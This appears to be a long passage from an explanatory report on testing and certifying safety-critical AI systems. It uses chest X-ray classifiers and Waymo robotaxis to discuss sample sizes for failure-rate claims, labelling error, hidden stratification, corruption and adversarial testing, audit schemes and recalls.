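The performance threshold in the summary is less useful to a hospital. It is an "area under the curve" above 0.95. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen film with a collapsed lung gets a higher score than a randomly chosen film without one. It shows how well the software ranks films, but not how many collapsed lungs it misses at the threshold the hospital will use. CXRDetectAI scored 0.979 and missed about 26 per 1,000 collapsed lungs, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 60. The older product that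 the company compared it with scored 0.963 and missed about 111 per 1,000. Both clear the 0.95 threshold, although one missed four times as many. (The two companies used different test films, so this is not a fair contest between the products.)

Another product, EFAI PNXXR, had a criterion closer to the four-part claim. Innolitics reports that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to exceed 80% for both the share of collapsed lungs detected and the share of other films correctly left unflagged. The company tested 800 films and reported detecting 97% of collapsed lungs. But the criterion is lenient, because with enough test films a product could meet it while missing 150 of every 1,000 collapsed lungs.

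A domain can also be broader than the evidence for it. The FDA cleared qXR-PTX-PE in 2023 for chest X-rays of adults. Its maker trained it mainly on data from India and tested it on 613 films from the United States, which was a demanding test of whether it would work elsewhere. The maker reported consistent results across age and sex. But only 12 films were known to come from the South, and the region was unknown for 145. An assessor who suspected that equipment or patients differed in the South would have had very little evidence of how well it worked there.

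### Labels in place of a definition

The classifier's claim uses the words "on which at least two of three radiologists see a collapsed lung" instead of the simpler "that show a collapsed lung" because nobody has a formula for testing whether an image shows one. The provider therefore has to use labelled examples in place of a definition. For qXR-PTX-PE, three chest radiologists, each with at least ten years' experience, labelled the images. Judged against their labels, the software found 190 of 201 collapsed lungs.

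The test therefore measures agreement with radiologists, who can be wrong. Suppose CT scans later show that the radiologists overlooked ten patients with a collapsed lung, making the total 210 instead of 200. If the classifier also missed those ten, its true miss rate would be 30 of 210, or 143 per 1,000, instead of the reported 100. That is above the limit of 120, but further testing against the same labels would not reveal it.

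The result can also change if the labellers apply a stricter definition. Suppose that 15 of the 200 cases involve only a thin rim of air and that the classifier missed 12 of them. If a second panel decides that such small cases don't count, the reported miss rate falls by more than half, to 8 of 185, or 43 per 1,000, even though the software is the same. A certificate should therefore state who labelled the films, what instructions they had and how they settled disagreements. It also helps to report how difficult the cases were. For fluid around the lung, its other target condition, the CXRDetectAI summary lists 162 small, 61 moderate and 24 large cases.

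A provider can specify some properties exactly, such as returning a score between 0 and 1, rejecting side views or finishing within ten seconds. These are worth checking, but a program could satisfy them all without being able to recognise a collapsed lung.

BSI's guidance divides dangerous software errors into coding errors and specification errors, where the software responds to an input in a way nobody foresaw. A learned system has little code to get wrong, so most of its dangerous errors will be specification errors. This is a problem because programmers find coding errors by comparing the program with its specification, and the classifier doesn't have one.

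### Two schemes that turn requirements into checks

Certification companies have begun to build such claims into their audits. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit catalogue that TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has been developing with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019. The catalogue covers software security, ethics and data privacy, but its core is a statistical test of whether the AI system works.

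The provider first defines the domain in three parts: the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for inputs, and a procedure for drawing test samples. It then sets minimum performance requirements based on the system's purpose, the law and a risk analysis. Finally, a statistical test on independent samples has to show that the system meets these requirements. The provider can demand stronger evidence for particularly critical ones. In one example from the paper, 94% accuracy on 100 samples is not enough evidence that a system meets a 90% minimum, but the same accuracy on 200 samples is.

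The sampling procedure addresses the trauma centre's problem. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine software that looks for scratches on metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. If the auditor draws parts at random, the software can score 80% by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. If the auditor draws equal numbers of each colour, an 80% score means it got at least 60% of the red parts right. Neither method is always better, since a factory that makes few red parts may not care about them. But a buyer who doesn't know which method the auditor used cannot interpret the score.

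The catalogue also lists mistakes that auditors found. Some developers trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but intended it for use across Europe. Some used image filters to imitate difficult conditions instead of collecting real examples. Others found systematic weaknesses in edge cases but ignored them because the average score was good. An audit that catches these mistakes is useful even if nobody can prove the system is correct.

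However, people still have to interpret the domain definition. Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully formalise it, so they borrow a standard from product liability law and read it as an "average informed user" would. This should settle most cases. But if the definition covers patients "standing or lying flat", two reasonable assessors could disagree about whether that includes a patient propped up at 45 degrees, and therefore about which films belong in the test.

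The Swiss scheme is broader. Forster and colleagues developed it with CertX, a certification company, by analysing 38 laws, standards and guidance documents. From these they derived objectives, each with one or more "means of compliance", which can be a process, a document or a technical method. They also identified 95 technical methods for assessing properties such as robustness and explainability, and selected 50 for practical testing. The selection criteria included relevance, running time and the computing resources required.

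For reliability, the scheme distinguishes between ordinary inputs, difficult inputs and inputs outside the domain. The system should give the right answer for an ordinary chest film and a usable answer for an underexposed one, and it should detect that a child's X-ray is outside its domain. This distinction helps organise tests, since the correct response to an unsuitable film is to refuse it.

The scheme has 62 objectives for human oversight and 36 for reliability but only two for safety, although some of the reliability objectives also bear on safety. It also has the same weakness as the AI Act, in that neither its objective on performance metrics nor the means of compliance sets a minimum. The applicant should define the metrics, and complies by choosing suitable ones, stating the expected performance and justifying the choice.

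Forster and colleagues tried their methods on two systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. This showed that the procedure can work on real systems, but not that certified systems fail less often.

Both schemes come partly from companies that earn money from certification. Seven of the 14 people who wrote the TÜV AUSTRIA paper work for the company or its joint venture, TRUSTIFAI. These companies have practical experience that academics lack, and a certifier whose approved products keep failing will lose its reputation. But applicants pay for their audits and can choose a more lenient competitor, and a longer catalogue gives certifiers more work to bill for. The paper acknowledges that its certificate confirms compliance with TÜV AUSTRIA's own catalogue and does not replace the assessment that the AI Act requires.

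### Guesses and overlooked hazards

The risk assessment of the classifier depended on a guess that one in 50 patients with an overnight miss would come to serious harm. If the true figure is one in ten, the estimates are five times too low. Under either figure, films left unread overnight are a serious problem, so the provider should introduce the one-hour rule and test whether it works. But the guess matters when someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, since that risk could be 1.5 cases a year or 7.5.

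Hazards that nobody thought of are a harder problem. The designers of the self-driving car in Arizona did not provide for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing, although any driver knows that people do this. The draft standard includes an annex of example hazards, and Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards* lists a planned checklist for AI risks. Such lists help companies avoid hazards that others have already met. They would help less with a hazard nobody has met, such as a software update in one hospital that starts inverting the colours of films from a single ward. Article 9 covers only "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks. It does require providers to evaluate new risks that appear in data from the system's use, but by then the system may already have harmed a patient.

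Even without reliable probabilities, a risk assessment is useful because testers can use it to choose what to test. They would not draw a separate sample of patients lying flat unless someone had first suspected that the classifier might fail on them. Testing can then measure how often it does. A written hazard list also lets an outside assessor, such as a radiologist, point out what is missing.

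It also helps to settle who bears the risk. The CXRDetectAI summary states that the software is not for ruling out a collapsed lung, so a hospital cannot use the clearance to justify leaving unflagged films until morning. A company could abuse this by forbidding a use it knows to be common. European law partly guards against that, because Article 9 requires providers to estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It is less clear whether they must also reduce the risks of misuse. One paragraph ties the duty to adopt controls to risks arising in intended use, while a later one calls for reducing all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated. On the first reading, the provider might only have to estimate the risk from the hospital's night shift, while on the second it would also have to reduce that risk, for example by building in the one-hour rule.

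## How many tests a failure-rate claim needs

The hospital that wants to send patients home without anyone reading their unflagged films needs a classifier that misses very few collapsed lungs. Suppose its assessor asks for a miss rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence. The smallest test that can support this claim uses 299 films of collapsed lungs, and the classifier must flag all of them.

Let p be the classifier's true miss rate and n the number of test films that show a collapsed lung. The classifier flags any one film with probability 1 − p and, if the results are independent, all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Independent here means that a miss on one film makes a miss on another no more likely. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1% would flag 100 films in a row about 37% of the time, so a perfect score on 100 films is weak evidence. It would flag 299 in a row just under 5% of the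 time, and a worse classifier would do so less often. If an assessor requires a perfect score on 299 films, a classifier with a true miss rate above 1% therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing.

For any other limit p, the provider finds n by setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, n is about 3/p. A limit ten times stricter therefore needs a test about ten times larger.

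| Highest miss rate claimed | Collapsed lungs needed, with no misses | Films to search for them | Years of films from one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 15,000 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150,000 | 15 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1.5 million | 150 |

The last two columns assume the example hospital's 200 collapsed lungs in 10,000 films a year. A provider can collect films from many hospitals at once, so even the testing in the bottom row is possible, though expensive.

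### What one miss costs

If the classifier misses one of the 299 films, the test rules out only miss rates above about 1.6%, instead of 1%. The probability of at most one miss is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. When p is 1%, this probability falls to 5% at n = 473, so a test that allows one miss needs 473 films, and one that allows two needs 628.

The provider has to choose the number of films and the number of permitted misses before it starts. If it plans for 299, sees one miss and then adds 174 films to reach 473, the classifier gets two chances to pass. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Reporting only the best of many versions is worse. If a provider tests ten versions with a true miss rate of 1%, each on its own 299 films, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets a perfect score.

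The test that permits no misses is the smallest, but good products often fail it. A classifier that misses 0.5% of collapsed lungs, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. A provider confident in its product may therefore prefer a larger test that permits a few misses.

The original classifier's 20 misses in 200 films did not support the claim that it misses at most 120 per 1,000. By the same method, 75 misses in 750 films, which is the same observed rate, would support it.

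### Rates too low to test

Showing that software meets aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure, one in a billion flight hours, requires about three billion hours of testing without a failure. A single copy of the software would have to run for 340,000 years. The fleet in Rushby's calculation flies about ten million hours before it retires, so establishing the rate for one failure condition would take the lifetime hours of 300 such fleets.

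Two papers from 1993 argued that testing alone cannot establish such rates for any software, whether or not it uses machine learning. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies day and night would wait 114 years on average to see one failure, which would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

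Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. On their assumptions, the observer should give the program a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million.

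Testing would still take too long if developers repaired each bug they found and extrapolated the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs, but the remaining bugs would become so rare that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

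Littlewood and Strigini explain that bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time.

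Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions, so that one version catches another's mistakes. If two versions each fail on one input in 100,000, independently, they fail together on one in ten billion. But both papers reject the assumption of independence, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a hospital runs two X-ray classifiers and acts if either flags a film. Each misses 20 of 200 collapsed lungs, so if their misses were independent, both would miss about two of the same ones. But if each misses eight of the ten in patients lying flat and 12 of the other 190, both will miss about seven of the same ones, even if their misses are independent within each group.

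Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to the flight requirement takes about 1.3 years. The X-ray classifier is such a system, since it receives roughly one film an hour and could process a million in a little over a day. But they also note that someone has to decide whether each answer is right. If three radiologists each spent a minute on every one of the 1.5 million films in the table's last row, they would need 75,000 hours in total. The provider could avoid most of this work by using only films whose original report mentions a collapsed lung, but that would leave out the collapsed lungs the hospital missed, which are probably among the hardest to detect.

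These arguments apply to extremely low failure rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its most demanding safety level. Yet another part of the standard acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. A provider can directly test a far more modest target, such as a miss rate of 1% or 0.1%. Such a target may also be good enough where people make many mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable machine could reduce the existing risk.

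### What driverless miles can show

Cars fall between these extremes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the no-failure formula to the death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

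Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing that they were safer at all would take about five billion miles. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which re-examined RAND's figures, such a fleet would be expected to kill about 43 people over that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not test-drive the cars enough to establish their safety before selling them. They thought a few million miles might be enough for injuries, which are about 70 times more common than deaths.

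The mileage has since grown greatly. Waymo (2026), the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported on 24 September that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, using a method described in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

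| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The figures imply about three crashes causing serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. Even with so few crashes, chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. The 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate is about 0.03 per million miles, still only a seventh of the human rate. The count is somewhat uncertain because Waymo identifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get one. On the other hand, it does not adjust the human figure upwards for unreported serious crashes.

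Waymo's total is almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but that does not show that its cars have passed RAND's test. The test requires no deaths, and Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together. RAND's human death rate also covers all roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. Another limit, raised by analysts in Quartz (2026), is that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

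The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The cars' crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

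This is useful outside support, though Waymo lists the institute among its research partners and supplied the mileage. The researchers also had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and kept only 22% of the 736 they considered across all companies. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because its competitors do not publish their driverless mileage. So there is now good evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries on the streets where they drive, but that evidence came from putting them into service.

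### When 3/p is the wrong number

The formula assumes that the tests resemble real use, that the results are independent, that someone has scored every answer correctly and that the system stays the same. Each of these assumptions can be false in practice.

Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to an environment, and that nobody knows how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. Even in the right environment, 299 tests without a miss provide little evidence about small groups of patients. If 15 of the 299 patients were lying flat and the program missed none of them, its miss rate for patients in that position could still be as high as 18%.

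Films are not independent if several come from the same patient. Suppose the 299 films come from only 100 patients, and the classifier always gives the same answer for all of a patient's films. The provider then has only 100 independent results, and can claim a miss rate of at most 3%, not 1%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, deal with a related problem, in which a failure on one run changes the chance of failure on the next. Their model has two unknowns, the overall probability of failure and the probability of failure immediately after another failure. The two are equal if the runs are independent, but the assessor doesn't have to assume independence.

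Labelling errors matter more as the claimed rate gets lower. If the radiologists who label the test films overlook one collapsed lung in 200 and the classifier misses the same ones, it could flag all 2,995 that they found and appear to meet the 0.1% limit, even though its true miss rate would be 0.5%.

The last assumption is especially hard to meet for companies that keep improving their products. In a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defends RAND's conclusion but describes it as "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. Waymo's comparison mostly pools all its releases, because splitting the miles between them would leave too few for each. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's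 effect so far, but it cannot show that the newest release is as safe as the older ones. If Waymo drove four million miles a week, it would have to leave its software unchanged for 69 weeks to collect 275 million miles on one release. Waymo relies instead on a separate safety review of each new release.

### Starting from earlier evidence

An assessor usually starts with some information. The developer may have built similar products, proved some properties of the design or tested it in simulation. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor use this evidence without assuming more than it supports.

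Suppose that before any road tests, an assessor is 90% confident that a car meets a safety goal so strict that it would almost never cause a death during the test. For the other 10%, the method assumes the least favourable case, in which the car's death rate is just above the permitted limit p. A much more dangerous car would soon cause a death, but one just over the limit is hard to tell from a safe one. The safe car is almost certain to complete n miles without a death, and the car just over the limit has a probability of about e⁻ᵖⁿ of doing so. Completing n miles without a death therefore multiplies the odds that the car is safe by about eᵖⁿ.

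The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. The test only has to roughly double the odds, which takes about 0.75/p miles instead of 3/p. For the human death rate, that is 69 million miles, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* compares with RAND's 275 million. The table applies the same calculation to other starting points.

| Confidence before testing | Miles without a death | Collapsed lungs without a miss, for a 1% limit |
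|---|---|---|
| 10% | 472 million | 512 |
| 50% | 270 million | 293 |
| 90% | 69 million | 75 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |
| No-failure formula | 275 million | 299 |

An assessor who thinks the car is as likely as not to meet the strict goal needs almost as many test miles as RAND calculated, and a more sceptical assessor needs more. An assessor who starts out 95% confident would need no tests, because that belief alone would satisfy the requirement. A developer therefore has a strong reason to argue for a high starting figure, since a small increase in it can remove the need for hundreds of millions of test miles.

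The advantage can also disappear once deaths occur during testing. A car that met the strict goal would hardly ever kill anyone, so deaths count heavily against the assessor's initial confidence. If testers see 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods in the comparison.

Littlewood and Strigini accept strong prior beliefs only when these have a scientific foundation, and they show how hard it is to get that foundation from a developer's record. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a development method, and all n products made with it so far have met their goal, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, the maker of the X-ray classifier would need eight earlier products, all successful. Those products would have to be similar to the new one, but there is no accepted measure of software similarity. The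 maker would also need evidence that each of the eight had met its goal. If that goal was a miss rate of 0.01%, each would have needed its own test on about 30,000 collapsed lungs.

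## Searching for edge cases

A test of 299 films can establish a low overall miss rate while leaving a small group of patients almost untested. Random samples contain few edge cases, so testers have to search for them. They also have to look for common groups that nobody has thought to consider separately.

### A good average that hid the untreated patients

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network that looks for collapsed lungs and other conditions on chest X-rays, using a public collection of 112,120 images of 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were on X-rays without a chest drain, the tube that lets out the trapped air. A radiologist then labelled the test X-rays by whether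 they showed a drain, and the team scored the network on each group separately.

The network's overall area under the curve was 0.87, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. Flags were right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected the easier group.

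A drain is a treatment, so its presence strongly suggests that a doctor has already found the collapsed lung. A network can score well by learning to recognise the drain. But the network did worst on untreated patients, who most need a fast reading. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* found the same pattern when it tested a similar network, CheXNet, on other films.

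The example classifier, which flagged 180 of 200 patients, could have the same problem. If 160 of the patients had drains and the classifier flagged 155 of them, it flagged only 25 of the 40 without drains. Its miss rate would be 10% overall but 37.5% for untreated patients.

### Breaking results down by group

The simplest way to search is to label the test X-rays by characteristics such as the patient's position or the make of machine, and score the network on each group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a network that found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, the kind a doctor is most likely to need help with.

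This method finds weaknesses only in groups that somebody has listed. Reviewing the errors can reveal other groups, as it did when the radiologist spotted the drains, but a reviewer may overlook a pattern that appears in only two or three films.

It also takes a lot of expert time. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial product that checks whether tubes and lines on chest X-rays are in the right place. A specialist radiologist and an intensive care doctor had to agree on the type and position of each device. The product's area under the curve for judging position ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 across types of device, and was lowest for thin lines inserted through the arm. Some types were too rare to score. All ten of the poorly placed breathing tubes that the product failed to flag were in patients with another device in the gullet.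 That is worth investigating, although many patients on ventilators have a feeding tube anyway.

The rarest group determines how much data is needed. The example hospital sees ten collapsed lungs a year in patients lying flat, so collecting 299 of them would take 30 years of its films. Splitting the data further also produces false alarms. Five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 groups, and at the usual 5% significance level one or two of them will look worse by chance.

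### Standard corruptions

Testers can also damage ordinary images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, to everyday photographs at five levels of severity. For each kind, testers add up a network's error rates over the five levels and divide by the total for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The network's score is the average over the 15 kinds, as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. The newer ResNet-50 scored 76.7, but it was also much better on clean photographs, and Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in how much accuracy networks lost when the images were corrupted.

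Scores have improved greatly since then. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an error of 19.6 on the benchmark for its largest model. However, *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers now train models on huge collections of web images, which already include blurred and noisy ones. A good score may therefore show only that the model has seen such images before. *LAION-C* instead uses six artificial distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One model classified 99.8% of clean photographs correctly, but only 45.2% of those rebuilt as mosaics and 24.6% of those partly covered with stickers. After training on these distortions, it reached 80.6% on the mosaics and 67.4% on the photographs with stickers.

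A provider can train a model for any published list of corruptions, and passing a test on that list is then weak evidence that the model can handle others. Robustness has still improved. Li and colleagues tested models on new distortions and found that the best matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers. Small models do less well. *Later Is Better (2026)* reports that small models modified to run faster averaged 41% to 51% accuracy on two harder sets of corruptions at the highest severity.

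Testers cannot reliably identify dangerous image corruptions by eye. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Severe darkening lowered the scores of nine of these models by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Resampling and warping the image caused the largest losses, up to 34 points. The maker of the X-ray classifier should therefore test what happens when a hospital's software resizes a film, even if the result looks fine to a radiologist.

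Corruption tests are easy to run because a computer can produce thousands of damaged copies overnight and the original labels usually still apply. But they would not have revealed the problem with chest drains, however much noise was added.

### Scenario catalogues and simulation

Testers need to test a system that acts over time, such as a driverless car, in whole situations. A scenario catalogue describes these situations in a form that engineers can vary. One entry might be "a pedestrian crosses the road away from a crossing", with settings for the pedestrian's speed, the car's speed and the light. A simulator then runs the variants without endangering anyone. This test would have suited the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

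The number of variants grows quickly. Ten settings with five values each give about 9.8 million combinations. Engineers can cover every pair of values in a few dozen runs, but those runs may miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

The scenarios in a catalogue also need the right pass criteria. If the test is "the car stops for a school bus" and the run ends when the car stops, a car that stops and then drives on too early will pass. A simulated result is only as reliable as the simulator, so engineers have to repeat some scenarios on a test track to check that the real car behaves the same way.

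### Automated search

A program can look for groups that people have missed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a standard algorithm to cluster films of collapsed lungs by the network's internal numbers, without giving it any information about drains. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of films showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. A radiologist comparing the two would have had a good chance of spotting the difference. On bone X-rays, though, the same algorithm produced clusters that barely differed in the features the team already knew to matter.

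In a simulator, a search program can start from a scenario that the car handles safely, change the settings slightly, and keep any change that brings the car closer to a collision. This can find failures far faster than random testing. It works less well if the danger appears suddenly, with no near misses to guide the search, and it can't find a hazard that the simulator doesn't include.

Because the program searches for crashes, 50 crashes in 1,000 scenarios does not mean that the car would crash in 5% of drives. Engineers then have to decide which of the 50 could happen on a real road, and this often takes longer than the search.

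### Inputs crafted by an attacker

Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish average performance on common corruptions from worst-case performance on small changes tailored to a particular classifier. For example, suppose an X-ray has a million pixels, changing any one by one grey level moves the classifier's score by 0.0000005, and these effects add up. Random noise of one grey level mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by about 0.0005. But an attacker who knows which way each pixel moves the score can choose changes that a radiologist would not notice and that together lower the score by 0.5, for example from 0.8 to 0.3.

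Article 15 of the AI Act mentions adversarial inputs, so providers of high-risk systems have to consider them. An attack test finds weaknesses that would almost never show up by accident, so it is essential for a system that fraudsters have a reason to deceive. It is less informative about how a system handles ordinary difficult conditions, such as a night shift with an old X-ray machine. The test requires specialists, preferably with access to the model's weights.

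A failed attack, unlike a mathematical proof, is only weak evidence of robustness, because someone else may have a better method. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted in 2019 that new attacks often quickly defeated new defences.

### Spain's instructions to providers

The robustness guideline from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, is not binding and is meant to help companies until harmonised standards arrive. The guideline recommends that the provider set robustness objectives and metrics, plan and run experiments, analyse and interpret the results, and decide whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the provider goes back and changes the system, the data or the experiments.

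One of AESIA's examples is software that helps the police identify false crime reports. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words in each at random, and checks whether the software's answers change.

The test is easy to repeat and would expose software that reacts to almost any change. It is much less likely to expose a single dangerous word. If the replacements come from a list of 10,000 words, one particular word replaces another in only about one variant in 200,000. Some replacements also change the meaning, for example from "stolen" to "borrowed", so somebody has to check whether the software was right to change its answer.

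AESIA acknowledges that such results apply only around the tested samples. It recommends making the tests as extensive as possible, which narrows the gaps between samples but doesn't close them. Like the AI Act, it leaves the thresholds to the provider. It says little about certifying robustness, and suggests that providers consider ethical licences and seals, which mostly govern how people may use a system.

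Another of AESIA's examples is more helpful. Software that ranks employees for promotion may lack data on some of them, for too many possible reasons to list. The hypothetical provider has the software flag every employee about whom it has less information than average, so that staff can check the record. This protects employees even when nobody foresaw why their data would be missing, because the software responds to the missing data itself.

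### Estimating what nobody has seen

Testers can estimate how often a system will meet a kind of case their tests missed. Suppose they sort 10,000 randomly chosen films into types, and 40 of the types contain only one film. Under the Good-Turing rule, which statisticians developed for counting species and words, the probability that the next film is of an unseen type is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

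We can see why by removing one film at random from the 10,000 and treating it as the next to arrive. Its type is new only if no other film in the set shares it. This is true of 40 films, so the removed film has a new type 0.4% of the time.

The example hospital would therefore see about 40 films of untested types in a year. The classifier may handle most of them correctly, so this is not a failure rate, but it helps limit how much these films could raise the failure rate. If the testers applied the rule to collapsed lungs alone and again got 0.4%, missing every film of an untested type would add at most about 0.4 percentage points to the miss rate.

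Like the sample-size formula, the rule assumes independent random draws from conditions of use that stay the same. Films from a corruption test, a scenario catalogue or an automated search can't be included, because testers chose them. A new X-ray machine could suddenly make every film a type that hasn't been seen before.

The estimate also depends on how the testers define the types. If they record only the patient's position, they may find no type that appears once, and the estimate will be zero. If they also record the machine, age, implants and side of the body, they may find thousands of types that appear once. The testers should therefore fix the definitions before they look at the films. Even then, the rule cannot account for a characteristic that nobody recorded. Films with and without drains were both common in the test set, so the estimate would have been reassuring even though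 it missed the problem with the drains.

### Robotaxis and school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and wait until it retracts its stop sign. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus and then drove on too early, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Waymo detected the event through its own monitoring. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after media reports, according to its record *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

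Waymo's cars had by then driven more than 100 million miles, according to Government Technology. It also quotes a complaint from the Austin school district that one car passed a bus while a student was still in the road. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes in the first months of the school year. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and had updated the software in all of them by 17 November. Waymo reported no collisions, so the fault would not have appeared in its crash statistics, however many miles its cars drove.

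The repair does not seem to have been enough. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, began looking into another school bus incident from 12 January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said every car had the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query ...*, an entry in an online registry of AI incidents.

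NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a May 2026 recall of cars that might slow for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

Closed lanes were a problem again in November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, both for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* adds that California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier, and that Waymo was still developing a fix for the closed-lane problem.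 The ban narrowed the domain of use, which protects people immediately, before engineers understand the fault.

None of this contradicts Waymo's crash figures. They left out freeways, and a car can have an excellent average record while mishandling school buses.

### When a failed search is evidence

Edge-case testing can show that a system had a particular weakness and that a repair reduced it, but not that no other weaknesses remain. A certifier who approves the X-ray classifier because testers ran out of ideas is relying partly on the testers' ability to think of edge cases.

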